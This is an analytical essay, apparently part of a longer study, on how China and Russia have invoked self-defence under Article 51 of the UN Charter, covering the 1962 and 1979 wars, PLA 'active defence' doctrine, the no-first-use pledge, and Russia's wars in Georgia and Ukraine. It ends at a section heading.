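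The fighting resumed in mid-November and became a rout. On 21 November China declared a ceasefire and promised to start withdrawing on 1 December. According to Puranik's *Himalayan Misadventure* (2014), the terms matched the October offer, except that China would now carry out its part whether or not India agreed. China reserved the right to strike back. India neither challenged the ceasefire nor obstructed the withdrawal, according to *What did China Gain at the End of the Fighting in November 1962?* (2012), a commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA. China withdrew behind the McMahon Line in the east but kept Aksai Chin.

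### Who was to blame in 1962

Neville Maxwell, who had reported from New Delhi for the London *Times*, gave the best-known defence of China in *India's China War*. *Time* summarised the book as arguing that India was the real culprit. Whiting (1975), an American study, says Maxwell saw India's forward policy as the main cause of the war. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* thought Maxwell had demolished the story of unprovoked Chinese aggression.

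But China was also moving forward. Bhutani (2012), in *Sino-Indian War, 1962 and the Role of Great Powers*, calls India's forward policy a response to China's "relentless advance" in the west. Bhutani served in India's embassy in Beijing until 1962 and is hardly neutral, but Whiting also found that China had moved its outposts forward to protect the Aksai Chin road. The American analyst Bruce Riedel, quoted by the Indian news site Scroll.in, thinks Mao had probably decided on firm action against Nehru as early as 1959.

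In *China's Decision for War with India in 1962*, Garver argues that Chinese leaders were largely right about India's advance on the border but largely wrong about Tibet, which they thought Nehru wanted to detach from China. Garver accepts much of Maxwell's case but adds a motive that had little to do with Indian border posts, the fear of losing Tibet.

Even if Maxwell is right that India was to blame for the war, it does not follow that China acted in lawful self-defence, because a government can provoke a war without committing an armed attack. India was reckless to put a few dozen soldiers on disputed ground, but this was not comparable to China's offensive along the whole frontier.

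### The invasion of Vietnam

In 1962 Taiwan's government still held China's seat at the UN, so Beijing argued its case outside the UN, for example in *Premier Chou En-lai's Letter to the Leaders of Asian and African Countries* (1962). By 1979 Beijing held the seat and had to defend its war with Vietnam under the UN Charter.

China had helped Vietnam against the United States, but the two had since quarrelled over their border, the Paracel Islands, the flight of ethnic Chinese from Vietnam, and Hanoi's ties with Moscow. In December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia and soon overthrew Pol Pot's government, which China supported. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council draft resolution calling for foreign troops to leave Cambodia.

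Deng Xiaoping, China's vice-premier and effective leader, said on a trip to the United States and Japan that Vietnam "must be taught the necessary lesson", according to Czechoslovakia's delegate at the UN Security Council's *2114th Meeting* (1979). On 12 February the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1979) protested to Vietnam's embassy about attacks in two Chinese border provinces. Foreign observers had seen the Chinese force near the border quadruple in three weeks to as many as 150,000 troops, according to an account in the Macau Daily Times. Vietnam had up to 100,000 soldiers in Cambodia and another 25,000 in Laos.

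On 17 February 1979 the Chinese army crossed into Vietnam. At the UN Security Council's *2115th Meeting* (1979), Vietnam's representative, Ha Van Lau, said that some 25 divisions had attacked along 1,400 kilometres of frontier and advanced up to 40 kilometres. Hanoi Times' *A look back at Vietnam war against Chinese invasion after 40 years* (2019) reports more than 600,000 Chinese soldiers and 10,000 civilian dead. These are Vietnamese figures, but the American delegate also said that Chinese troops in Vietnam were as numerous as the more than 100,000 Vietnamese troops in Cambodia.

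China reported to the UN the same day it attacked Vietnam. *Letter dated 17 February 1979 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Chen, 1979) cited Article 51 and attached an official statement. The statement said that in six months Vietnam had committed more than 700 armed provocations and killed or wounded more than 300 Chinese guards and inhabitants. It said China's frontier troops had been "driven beyond forbearance" and had risen in counterattack. They did not want "a single inch" of Vietnam, it said, and would return to defending their own border after "counterattacking the Vietnamese aggressors as they deserve".

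On 5 March China announced that it had achieved its goals, and on 16 March that all its troops were home. That evening the UN Security Council voted on a draft from five Southeast Asian countries asking all parties to cease fire and withdraw from both Vietnam and Cambodia. The Council's *2129th Meeting* (1979) records that thirteen members, including China, voted for the draft and the Soviet Union vetoed it. Chen Chu, China's representative, objected to a paragraph expressing regret at China's "just action" but welcomed the demand for withdrawal, which by then affected only Vietnam. He said that China had "kept our word" and would strike back if the incursions resumed. Ha had told the Council before the vote that Vietnamese resistance and foreign condemnation were forcing China to withdraw.

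### Border incidents or Cambodia

China and Vietnam had each counted the other's violations for years. China's figures come from Chen's speech to the UN Security Council. *Letter dated 17 February 1979 from the Permanent Representative of Viet Nam* (Lau, 1979) contains Vietnam's figures up to 1977. The Soviet delegate gave Vietnam's figure for 1978, which covers only armed incursions.

| Year | Incidents China blamed on Vietnam | Violations Vietnam blamed on China |
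|---|---|---|
| 1974 | over 100 | 179 |
| 1975 | 400 or more | 294 |
| 1976 | over 900 | 812 |
| 1977 | 752 | 873 |
| 1978 | 1,108 | 583 |

Some of the violence was probably real. Chen gave dates and places: ten hours of machine-gun fire at Longbang on 11 January, mines that killed or wounded 20 guards at the end of the month, and shots at two trains on 12 February. Ha called the whole list "a tissue of lies", but Vietnam also reported killings on the border.

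The border incidents do not explain the timing of the 1979 war well. China counted more than 900 of them in 1976 and did not invade, and the total for 1978 was only about a fifth higher. Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia was the bigger change, and China attacked less than two months after the Vietnamese invasion began. Deng's talk of teaching Vietnam a lesson also fits a punishment better than a defence of the border.

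Chen told the Council that the border attacks were "closely linked" with Vietnam's expansion in Indochina. A later Chinese account, Our China Story's *China's Self-defence Counterattack Against Vietnam started*, puts Hanoi's regional ambitions first among the causes.

Yet China never based its legal case on Cambodia, although that might have been the better argument. Vietnam had plainly invaded Cambodia, and the ousted government, which still held its UN seat, told the Council that it supported China's "just measures". With a request from that government, China could have claimed collective self-defence. Instead Chen said that the occupation of Cambodia and the border fighting were "entirely different in nature". Perhaps Beijing did not want to tie its campaign to a Vietnamese withdrawal from Cambodia that it could not force in a few weeks. Vietnamese troops stayed there until 1989.

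### How the label works

China called its invasions of India and Vietnam counterattacks, treating a series of smaller incidents as together amounting to an earlier attack. An official Chinese text from autumn 1962 in the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists Indian posts and clashes, ending with the alleged offensive of 20 October, and says that they "all add up" to Indian responsibility for the war. In 1979 China alleged no Vietnamese offensive on that scale, so its case depended much more on the combined weight of smaller incidents.

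Gill and Ducheine accept this method for connected incidents, and the International Court of Justice left the possibility open in 1986. But a total gives little indication of how grave the incidents were. Vietnam counted 2,158 violations between 1974 and 1977, of which it classed 1,355 as armed patrols, 566 as illegal farming and only 61 as attacks or kidnappings. If China's total gave it a right of self-defence, Vietnam could have claimed the same right from its own total, and each country would have been entitled to invade the other.

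In the Security Council, the United States accepted that there had been many incidents but said that they "in no way" gave China the right to attack. Britain deplored "the Chinese armed attack on Viet Nam" whatever the provocation, using the term "armed attack" from Article 51 of the UN Charter.

A state facing repeated sabotage could use the same method, treating the acts together as an armed attack even if no single act was one. If someone damaged several Chinese AI laboratories over a year, Beijing could cite its own precedent for doing this.

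The word "limited" is meant to meet the requirement of proportionality. Chen described "limited counter-attacks" by frontier troops. Ha asked who could believe that 25 divisions with armour and air support were frontier troops, and recalled that the Johnson administration had also called its war in Vietnam limited. Under the ordinary test of proportionality, China could do what was needed to stop the incursions. That might include destroying gun positions across the border, but it is much harder to justify destroying power plants, mines and sugar refineries, as Vietnam said the invaders had done.

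China then cited its withdrawal as evidence of its intentions. A Chinese official briefing friendly ambassadors in November 1962 said that withdrawing unilaterally was enough to show China's "great sincerity", according to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Withdrawal is good evidence that a government did not want the territory it gave back. But Article 2(4) prohibits more than conquest, and troops also withdraw after a punitive expedition.

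### Testing the label against the law

On the strict reading of Article 51, the Indian offensive that China alleged on 20 October 1962 would have justified a response, but it probably never happened. China's case would then depend on whether the posts and skirmishes together amounted to an armed attack. In 1979 Chen quoted the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" and argued that the border incidents satisfied it. So China accepted the strict condition, at least in its pleading, but interpreted "armed attack" broadly.

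Anticipatory self-defence gives China a somewhat better case in 1962. India had ordered its army to clear Chinese troops off the frontier, which gave China some reason to expect an attack. But the order would at most have justified hitting the forces about to carry it out, and China attacked in both sectors, which are hundreds of kilometres apart. In 1979 Chen quoted Vietnamese leaders on preparing for "a large-scale war", but offered no evidence that an invasion was imminent. With so many of its soldiers in Cambodia and Laos, Vietnam was badly placed to start a second war, against a much larger country.

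Preventive force better describes what China seems to have wanted. China stopped India from consolidating its posts, and it tried to check Vietnam before Vietnam and the Soviet Union dominated Indochina. In the February statement, China warned that unchecked Vietnamese aggression would endanger the whole of Asia. Most lawyers reject prevention as a legal ground for using force, and China did not plead it. China's promise to hit the Vietnamese "as they deserve" also sounds like armed reprisal, which is no more lawful.

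China also made an argument in 1962 that did not depend on self-defence. Its ceasefire declaration, quoted in Outlook India's *China's Seizure of Territory in Ladakh Reinforces Its Sharp Political Messages*, said that China's guards had so far been "fighting on Chinese territory". If so, China had not invaded India and had no invasion to justify. But four weeks before the declaration, China had said that each side should respect the other's actual control until they settled the boundary, and its troops had since overrun land that India controlled.

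### Timing, warning and limits

China warned both opponents before it attacked. The warnings grew out of ordinary diplomatic protests, and a government that had received dozens of these could easily miss the one that signaled an attack. China also timed its attacks, striking India during the Cuban missile crisis and Vietnam while much of the Vietnamese army was abroad, though the timing against India may have been luck. It chose to end each war early, after fighting far beyond the area where the dispute had started. The other side could not have judged from the warnings how large the attack would be.

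The wars of 1962 and 1979 are very little evidence for a general rule that China protests, waits, attacks in force and then withdraws. Both were land wars against neighbours without nuclear weapons, and a later leader might weigh such decisions quite differently from Mao and Deng. Choosing only these wars also leaves out the times when China had a grievance and did not invade. It used diplomacy after the deaths in Belgrade in 1999 and the loss of a pilot in 2001. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, on the same western frontier as in 1962, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. Each government blamed the other for crossing the line, and China could have described an attack as another self-defensive counterattack, but it negotiated.

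Chinese officers drew lessons from the wars of 1962 and 1979, and the military doctrine of active defence builds on the same idea of striking only after the enemy has struck.

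## Active defence and who fired the first shot

Active defence is China's name for a military strategy that is defensive overall but relies on offensive operations once a war has started. The official definition, in the defence white paper *China's Military Strategy* (Xinhua, 2015), combines "strategic defense and operational and tactical offense" and commits China to "post-emptive" strikes, meaning strikes made after the enemy has struck. It ends with a slogan promising that "We will not attack unless we are attacked" and that China will surely counterattack if it is.

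The slogan does not define an attack. Chinese military writers have addressed this by distinguishing the first shot in politics from the first shot in tactics. By their account, China could open fire first and still be responding to an attack.

### From Mao's formula to the white papers

Both the concept and the slogan come from Mao, who had civil war in mind. In 1936, after the Nationalists had nearly destroyed the Red Army, he wrote that the only real defence was active defence, "for the purpose of counter-attacking and taking the offensive". He used the slogan in a 1939 interview about clashes with Nationalist troops, who were then nominally his allies against Japan. He was warning a domestic rival, not interpreting a treaty. Xinhua's *China's new military roadmap adheres to peaceful development* (2015) says the slogan later became a household idiom.

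China has kept the term "active defence" through several quite different war plans. *Entering the Dragon's Lair*, a study by the American research institute RAND, describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, planned in the late 1970s to stop a Soviet invasion near the border. Luring the enemy deep into the country, as Mao had done, would have meant giving up industrial cities. After 1985 the PLA prepared for short, limited wars anywhere around China's edges. It saw in the 1991 Gulf War how quickly a modern air force could paralyse an army with Chinese and Soviet weapons, and in 1993 it turned to "local wars under high-technology conditions". By 2015 it emphasised information systems and the sea.

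Ramana (2025), in *Understanding China's Active Defense Strategy*, traces the term "active defence" through successive white papers, including those of 2000, 2004 and 2006. In 2004 the government linked active defence to a faster technological overhaul of the armed forces, which Ramana takes as a sign that the guidelines behind the term had changed.

The 2019 white paper kept the definition nearly word for word. HCSS's *Sunzi, the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026), a study from a Dutch research institute, quotes the white paper's claim that China's socialist system, peaceful development and culture of harmony all make its defence policy defensive. That October, PLA Daily (2019), the armed forces' newspaper, called active defence a permanent principle and "by no means an expedient". The first benefit it listed was that active defence helps China hold the political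 and diplomatic initiative. China kept the commitment in Article 6 of the National Defence Law when it revised the law in December 2020. The revised law also allows China to mobilise if its "development interests" are threatened, though mobilisation is not itself an attack.

### Defensive strategy and offensive operations

Chinese doctrine divides war into three levels: strategy, campaigns and tactics. 謝 (Hsieh Mao-sung), a reserve colonel in Taiwan's air force, explains that active defence is defensive only at the strategic level, which covers the war as a whole. In campaigns and battles it calls for attack.

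If a foreign army crossed China's border and the PLA bombed that army's airfields hundreds of kilometres away the next morning, the bombing would be an offensive operation in a defensive war. The right of self-defence under the UN Charter would allow it, provided that it was necessary and proportionate.

According to RAND, Chinese military authors insist on seizing the initiative from the outset more uniformly than on anything else. They expect a high-technology war to be short, so the side that loses the first battle may have no chance to recover. An article in the PLA's newspaper warned in 1999 that a country that only defends itself is "bound to fold its hands and await destruction". An officer who believes this has a strong reason to shoot first, even though the officer should wait under the official definition of active defence.

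### The political first shot

*The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, offers a way out. The Academy published it in Chinese in 2001 and in English four years later. The argument in Peng and Yao (2005), *The science of military strategy*, runs as follows:

1. China gains mastery by striking only after the enemy has struck.
2. This does not oblige it to wait passively for a blow, or to give up good opportunities in campaigns and battles.
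3. The "first shot" on the plane of politics is different from the "first shot" on the plane of tactics.
4. If any country or organisation violates another country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, the victim has the right to fire the first shot on the plane of tactics.

The argument depends on what its fourth step means by violating sovereignty and territorial integrity. If this means invasion, the passage adds little to Article 51, since nobody thinks an invaded country must let the invader's soldiers fire first. But governments use the phrase for much less than invasion. China has applied it to arms sales to Taiwan, foreign warships near islands it claims, and visits by foreign politicians. None of these is an armed attack. If they count as the political first shot, Peng and Yao have replaced the Charter's condition with a far weaker one. They do not make clear which meaning they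 intend.

A Chinese analyst named Lu gave a similar definition earlier, in a 1996 article that RAND discusses. Lu counts any military activities "aimed at breaking up China territorially and violating its sovereignty" as the enemy's first strike. This definition is narrower in that the activities must be military. But RAND points out that it is still broad enough for China to treat an American deployment during a Taiwan crisis as a "strategic first shot" before any American has fired.

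Peng and Yao present their rule as a right of every country. The Philippines could therefore invoke it against Chinese coastguard ships in waters that Manila claims, and India could invoke it against Chinese patrols in the Himalayas. The Chinese government would hardly accept that either country was entitled to open fire on that basis.

### How much authority the textbooks have

Western specialists take *The Science of Military Strategy* seriously. Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army textbooks* (2015) quotes analysts who treat the Academy's three editions, of 1987, 2001 and 2013, as authoritative statements of the PLA's strategic thinking, and the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)* agrees. The book is authoritative on what senior officers think and teach, but the party leadership decides when to fight, and the foreign ministry would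 write the letter to the Security Council.

The 2020 edition is the PLA National Defense University's own textbook, not a successor to the 2013 edition, which a different institution published under the same title. CSIS's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), an American translation of the chapter on deterrence, describes the textbook as a study reference for senior officers. Differences between the two books may reflect the views of two faculties rather than a change of policy.

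All three editions keep active defence as their foundation. The 2013 edition gives more room to "forward defence", which means meeting a threat further from China's territory, and to space and cyberspace, which the 2001 edition barely covers. Forward defence makes the question of the first shot harder, because the further from home the PLA fights, the less its operations look like a response to an attack on China. The National Defense University edition discusses at greater length how new technology, including civilian technology with military uses, affects deterrence.

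The English translation is somewhat suspect as evidence. The PLA chose to publish it for foreigners, so the passage on the first shot may have been partly a warning to Washington about Taiwan. Such a warning could be sincere, but the PLA would still have had a reason to make the threshold sound low.

### The Anti-Secession Law

Under China's Anti-Secession Law, a political event can serve as the first shot in a conflict over Taiwan. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law on 14 March 2005 by 2,896 votes to none, with two abstentions. Under Article 8, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means and other necessary measures" if "Taiwan independence" forces bring about the island's secession under any name or by any means, if a major incident entailing secession occurs, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

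None of these conditions requires anyone to use violence. A referendum or a new constitution could satisfy the first. The third requires only a judgement in Beijing that talks have become hopeless. The State Council, the government's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, decide on the measures, carry them out and report to the legislature's standing committee afterwards.

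Chinese lawyers would object to treating this as a doctrine of self-defence. Beijing considers Taiwan an internal matter, so it holds that it can suppress a secession by force without first suffering an armed attack. Anyone who thinks the Charter protects a territory that has had its own government and army for more than seventy years will reject that argument, which in any case does not cover force against an American fleet. Against the United States, China would have to plead self-defence, and it could argue that Washington had fired the political first shot by helping to detach part of China, thereby attacking its territorial integrity.

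China's Anti-Secession Law says the state "shall" use non-peaceful means against Taiwan under certain conditions, but the leaders who would order an attack also decide whether those conditions have been met. China did not use force when Taiwan's voters re-elected governments that Beijing called separatist. The law is best understood as advance notice of how China would justify force, and it applies only to Taiwan. China has no comparable law that makes sabotage of a laboratory or power station a ground for force.

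### Preemption or ordinary initiative

In 1996 Lu plainly thought active defence allowed China to start a war, at least in military terms. Lu argued that China was weaker than the United States and would lose if it let American forces finish assembling, so it should strike while they were still arriving. Iraq, in Lu's view, had missed this chance in the Gulf War. The targets would include ports, airfields and command networks, and special forces would carry out sabotage behind the lines. An internal PLA volume from 2000 suggests using a military exercise as cover for the preparations.

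Lu calls this a "preemptive strike". Legally, it would be anticipatory self-defence if the enemy were hours from attacking, but preventive force if the enemy were moving forces only to deter China. Lu does not distinguish between the two, and insists that the strike fits "a strategic framework of gaining mastery by striking only after the enemy has struck". HCSS also finds a tactical preference for a surprise first blow within China's defensive strategy.

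Others see active defence as much less threatening. Holmes, in *US vs China War*, traces it to Mao's efforts to save a weak army and takes it to mean offensive operations and tactics for a defensive purpose. AMTI's *Messages from China's National Defense White Paper* goes further and reads the 2015 paper as an assurance to Southeast Asia that China will not fire "the first gun". On this reading, seizing the initiative is standard military advice for a war that someone else has started.

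That is a fair reading of the white papers, though even there the government tells its forces to "seize the strategic initiative", not just the tactical one. It is a poor reading of Lu, but Lu was a single author writing thirty years ago about a much weaker PLA. RAND also admits that it is often unclear whether such writings concern the United States or only Taiwan. RAND assumed that China would use any tactic it described once it had the means, which is prudent for a defence planner but tends to overstate what China intends.

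The two readings disagree mainly about when a war begins, and less about tactics. Active defence rules out most surprise attacks if war begins with the first exchange of fire. But if war begins when an opponent violates China's sovereignty, a surprise attack can count as a counterattack, much as China described its offensives of 1962 and 1979. The official texts leave this open. China could clarify the point in a sentence if it wanted to reassure its neighbours. It has not done so in three decades of white papers, so the vagueness is probably useful to it.

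A Chinese lawyer could reject Lu's version and follow Huang Yao (2006), who argues in the law journal *Faxue Yanjiu* that the law should in principle forbid striking first, but notes growing international support for anticipatory self-defence in extreme cases. Huang says that preventive force clearly lacks a legal basis and that the Security Council remains the best answer to such threats. Under that test, China could hit American ships that were about to fire, but not ships that were still on their way. Huang was writing about terrorism, and the article does not bind the government.

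### Cyberspace and outer space

China has said little officially about attacks in outer space and cyberspace. In 2015 the government promised to deal with threats from both domains "to maintain the common security of the world community". It did not say what kind of intrusion or damage would count as an attack, or whether China might respond with missiles.

The textbooks discuss fighting more than thresholds. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy*, the 2001 edition urged officers to "gain the initiative through striking first" in information operations. The Academy's 2013 edition and the National Defense University's 2015 edition put relatively more weight on defence. But the 2015 edition still said that "whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace will win the initiative in war", and PLA writers elsewhere want officers to identify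 an opponent's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The change seems to be one of emphasis, and may also reflect the Chinese economy's increased dependence on vulnerable networks.

A first shot is especially hard to recognise in a computer network because the same hidden software can steal files now and shut down a power grid later. An officer who finds it cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether it is espionage, which states generally tolerate, or preparation for an attack.

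### The no-first-use pledge

China's rule for nuclear weapons is far clearer. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, it promised never to be the first to use them "at any time or under any circumstances". It repeated the pledge in the 2019 white paper and in a November 2025 paper on arms control. Russia, by contrast, publishes conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons first.

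The Academy's 2013 textbook calls nuclear counterattack the "sole form" in which China would use nuclear weapons in combat, according to the Jamestown Foundation. It uses the same Chinese phrase, *houfa zhiren*, for striking second in nuclear and in conventional war, but the similarity is misleading. The nuclear pledge concerns the use of a particular weapon, so a violation of sovereignty cannot count as the enemy's first strike. Even a devastating conventional attack on China would not release it from the pledge.

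Foreign analysts and some Chinese ones nevertheless doubt how far it reaches:

- **Launch on warning.** The 2013 authors considered it consistent with the pledge for China to launch once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were in flight, before any had landed. A false alarm would then turn a second strike into a first one.
- **Taiwan.** Some analysts have asked whether the promise covers nuclear use on territory that China regards as its own. The official wording contains no such exception.
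- **Conventional attacks on nuclear forces.** If precision weapons destroyed much of China's arsenal, its leaders would have to choose between the pledge and the rest of their deterrent.

The last and most serious doubt about China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first concerns non-nuclear attacks. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), an American survey, reports that Chinese authors think mutual vulnerability allowed China to make the pledge, because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. They also write that some non-nuclear capabilities can now undermine a nuclear deterrent, or do damage on the scale of a nuclear strike. A 2004 handbook for the missile forces went further and discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatened conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, large dams or major cities. The handbook discussed threats rather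 than use, and may have described a bluff, but such a threat works only if the opponent thinks China might break its pledge.

When Wortzel wrote his monograph on the missile forces, Chinese officials regularly repeated the no-first-use pledge but published very little about how they would use those forces in a war. Nobody can verify a promise of this kind. By American estimates, the arsenal has grown from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 600. This growth is consistent with either keeping or breaking the pledge, since a larger force is better able both to survive a first strike and to carry one out.

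### A damaged facility

Suppose the Chinese government regards a large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia as strategically vital, and the centre's cooling system fails. Thousands of chips overheat, and repairs will take eight months. Nobody is hurt. Investigators find that someone altered the control software. Chinese intelligence thinks, with moderate confidence, that the United States was responsible, but Washington denies it.

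China would have a good legal complaint but a weak case for using force. Physical damage on this scale may well be an unlawful use of force, but with no casualties and only one site hit, it is doubtful that the damage is grave enough to be an armed attack. China would also have to prove who did it. And since the damage is already done, a missile strike in response would look like an armed reprisal unless China could show that more sabotage was coming.

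Active defence removes the first of these obstacles but not the second. Secretly wrecking a building in Inner Mongolia violates China's sovereignty on almost any definition, so under Peng and Yao's rule the saboteur has fired the political first shot, and China may fire the tactical first shot. The rule sets no minimum amount of damage. It also sets no standard of proof, so whoever assesses the intelligence in Beijing decides.

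Having a right to respond with force would not oblige China to use it. Once China's leaders had publicly named a culprit, they would be under pressure to keep the slogan's promise that China will "surely" counterattack, but they could do so with sabotage of their own. The 2015 white paper also tells the armed forces to control crises and handle "possible chain reactions". If it is unclear who carried out the sabotage, a government that does not want a war can keep investigating. A nuclear response would break the pledge, however valuable the chips were.

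The timing could matter more than the damage. In a quiet month, the failure would probably remain a matter for the security services. If it happened while American carriers were moving towards Taiwan, Chinese officers might think it matched the start of a campaign as their own manuals describe it, with attacks on the enemy's command and information systems. They would have to decide quickly whether the data centre was an isolated target or the first of many, and their training would have taught them that the weaker side loses if it waits to find out. The risk would be greater if the site or its power supply also served a military command network, whether or not the saboteurs knew it.

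## Russia's claims of self-defence, from Georgia in 2002 to Ukraine in 2022

Russian officials have been more open than Chinese ones about wanting to strike first. After 2002 several claimed a right to strike terrorist bases abroad, and in May 2022 Putin described the invasion of Ukraine as preemptive. But in its letters to the Security Council about its wars with Georgia and Ukraine, Russia claimed ordinary self-defence under Article 51.

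### The Pankisi Gorge

On 11 September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, Putin threatened to use force in Georgia. Fighters from Chechnya, where Russia was at war with separatists, were sheltering across the border in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. Lavrov (2002) sent Putin's statement to the UN in *Letter dated 11 September 2002*. In it, Putin complained of territories whose governments were "unable or unwilling to counteract the terrorist threat". He said Russia reserved the right to act under Article 51 unless Georgia secured the border and stopped the raids. He also asked the General Staff for proposals on striking "reliably identified terrorist bases during pursuit operations".

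Putin argued that a state attacked by armed groups may use force in the country they attack from if that country cannot or will not stop them. He did not accuse Georgia of sending the fighters. The United States later used the same argument to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. Many governments reject the argument because the country being bombed may not have attacked anyone.

Georgia made that objection at once. Adamia (2002), in *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002*, forwarded a reply from Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze. Shevardnadze called Putin's statement "an undisguised threat of force" and said that Article 51 did not apply because Georgia had not attacked Russia. He described the fighters as mostly Russian citizens whom Russia's army had driven over the border. He added that observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had recorded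 Russian aircraft attacking Georgian villages.

Civil Georgia's *Russia Disseminates Putin's Statement in the UN* described the planned operations as "pre-emptive strikes". The term fits only loosely, because Putin's statement covered both chasing raiders back to their base, which is a response to an attack, and bombing a camp where people are planning their next raid, which is anticipatory self-defence at best.

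RFE/RL reported that Sergei Ivanov, Russia's defence minister, had promised to present specific plans of attack soon. The OSCE (2002) reported that its chairman was "deeply disturbed" by the tension. In October Putin and Shevardnadze met and agreed to cooperate on the border, and Russia did not carry out its threat.

### Terrorist bases in any region

In October 2003 the defence ministry published a paper on modernising the armed forces. When Ivanov presented it, he said that Russia could not rule out using force preventively if its interests or its obligations to allies required it. A country's interests are not a ground for force under the Charter, and Ivanov's claim was much wider than the one Putin had made about Georgia.

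In September 2004 militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia. More than 330 people died, over half of them children. Days later General Yuri Baluyevsky, the chief of the General Staff, said that Russia would carry out preventive strikes on terrorist bases in any region of the world, though not with nuclear weapons. He did not say that an attack had to be imminent or that the host government had to consent. Russia could have defended a particular strike more narrowly, as a response to an ongoing campaign of attacks, but Baluyevsky was warning terrorists rather than setting out a legal justification.

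Parliament then gave the policy a basis in Russian law. A counter-terrorism law of March 2006 allowed the president to send the armed forces against terrorists abroad, with the approval of the Federation Council, the upper house. The Federation Council gave that approval in July, after gunmen in Iraq killed Russian embassy staff. Authorisation under Russian law does not give Russia a right under international law to use force against another country.

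### Georgia in 2008

On the night of 7 August 2008 Georgian artillery shelled Tskhinvali, the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia where Russian peacekeepers had served since 1992. Russian troops crossed the border, drove the Georgian forces out and advanced into undisputed Georgian territory. The fighting lasted five days. Georgia wrote to the UN on 9 August, and the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 9 August 2008* (2008) lists a presidential ordinance, a letter from the foreign minister and a decision of parliament as enclosures. Russia sent its own letter two days later, citing Article 51.

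Russia's best argument concerned its peacekeepers. Georgian fire killed some of them, and an attack on a state's troops can be an armed attack even if they are stationed abroad. Its argument that it was protecting Russian citizens was much weaker, because most of them were South Ossetians to whom Russia had issued passports over the previous few years. If that were enough, any government could create a right to intervene in a neighbouring country by issuing passports there.

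Russian officials also accused Georgia of genocide and said that about 2,000 people had died in Tskhinvali. Russian investigators later counted 162 dead civilians.

In 2009, a European Union fact-finding mission led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini found that Georgia had no legal justification for shelling Tskhinvali, and that Russia could defend its peacekeepers. But it also found that much of what Russia did next went far beyond defence, that the passports Russia had issued to South Ossetians gave it no right to intervene, and that the evidence did not support Russia's charge of genocide. No other independent body has come as close to accepting a Russian claim of self-defence, and the mission's finding in Russia's favour covers only the first hours of the war.

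Kosovo had declared independence in February 2008, and Russia had condemned the Western governments that recognised it. On 26 August Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region of Georgia. President Medvedev argued that nobody could now tell the Ossetians and Abkhazians that what was good for the Kosovo Albanians was not good for them. His charge of inconsistency applied equally to Russia, which still held that Kosovo's independence was illegal.

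The war also led to a new Russian law. In November 2009 parliament allowed the president to use the army abroad for four purposes:

- to repel an attack on Russian forces stationed there
- to repel or prevent an armed attack on another state that has asked for help
- to protect Russian citizens from armed attack
- to fight piracy and protect shipping

The word "prevent" in the law lets Russia act on behalf of an ally before anyone has attacked that ally, even if no attack is imminent.

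### Crimea in 2014

In late February 2014 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv after months of protests, and parliament voted to remove him. Within days, Russian soldiers without insignia had taken over Crimea, where Russia leased a naval base. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March, after a referendum held under the soldiers' control.

Russia did not send the Security Council a self-defence letter about Crimea. There had been no attack to report, and for weeks Putin denied that the soldiers were Russian. Russia made two other arguments.

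At the Council on 3 March, Churkin held up a letter in which Yanukovych asked Russia to use its army to restore order. A government may invite foreign troops, but Yanukovych had left the capital and no longer controlled the country, and under Ukraine's constitution only parliament can decide to admit foreign forces. Even a valid invitation to restore order would not have permitted Russia to annex Crimea.

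Putin's main argument was self-determination. In his annexation speech he quoted the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which had advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law. He reasoned that if Kosovo could leave Serbia without its permission, Crimea could leave Ukraine. But no state annexed Kosovo, and the Court did not say that Kosovo had a right to secede or that other states had a duty to recognise it. The Court also explained that a declaration can be illegal if it is connected with an unlawful use of force, and Russian troops were holding Crimea when its parliament declared independence.

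In 2009, Russia had told the International Court of Justice that Kosovo's declaration of independence was illegal. It had accepted that a people might secede in truly extreme circumstances, such as when its own government threatened its existence with an outright armed attack, but nothing of the kind had happened in Crimea.

### What Russia told the UN in 2022

War broke out in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, in the spring of 2014 between the Ukrainian army and Russian-backed forces of two self-declared republics, Donetsk and Luhansk. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024) states that Russia recognised both republics on 21 February 2022. The next day it signed treaties of mutual assistance with them, and they asked for military help. At six in the morning Moscow time on 24 February, Putin announced a "special military operation".

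That day Nebenzia notified the Security Council under Article 51. His letter, S/2022/154, is a few lines long and encloses Putin's televised address to the Russian public. The letter itself identifies no armed attack and does not specify whether Russia was defending itself or somebody else, so the legal case has to be found in the address. The Russian Federation (2022) attached both documents to a paper it sent to the ICJ in March.

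Putin began his speech with NATO's expansion and a list of Western wars, and turned to the law only near the end. He said that the two republics had asked for help and that he was acting under Article 51, with the Federation Council's permission, to carry out the treaties. He said the purpose was to protect people from "humiliation and genocide". He also said that Russia was defending itself "from the threats created for us and from a worse peril". These three justifications each have different problems. Putin did not claim in the speech that Ukraine had attacked Russian territory.

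### Defending two new republics

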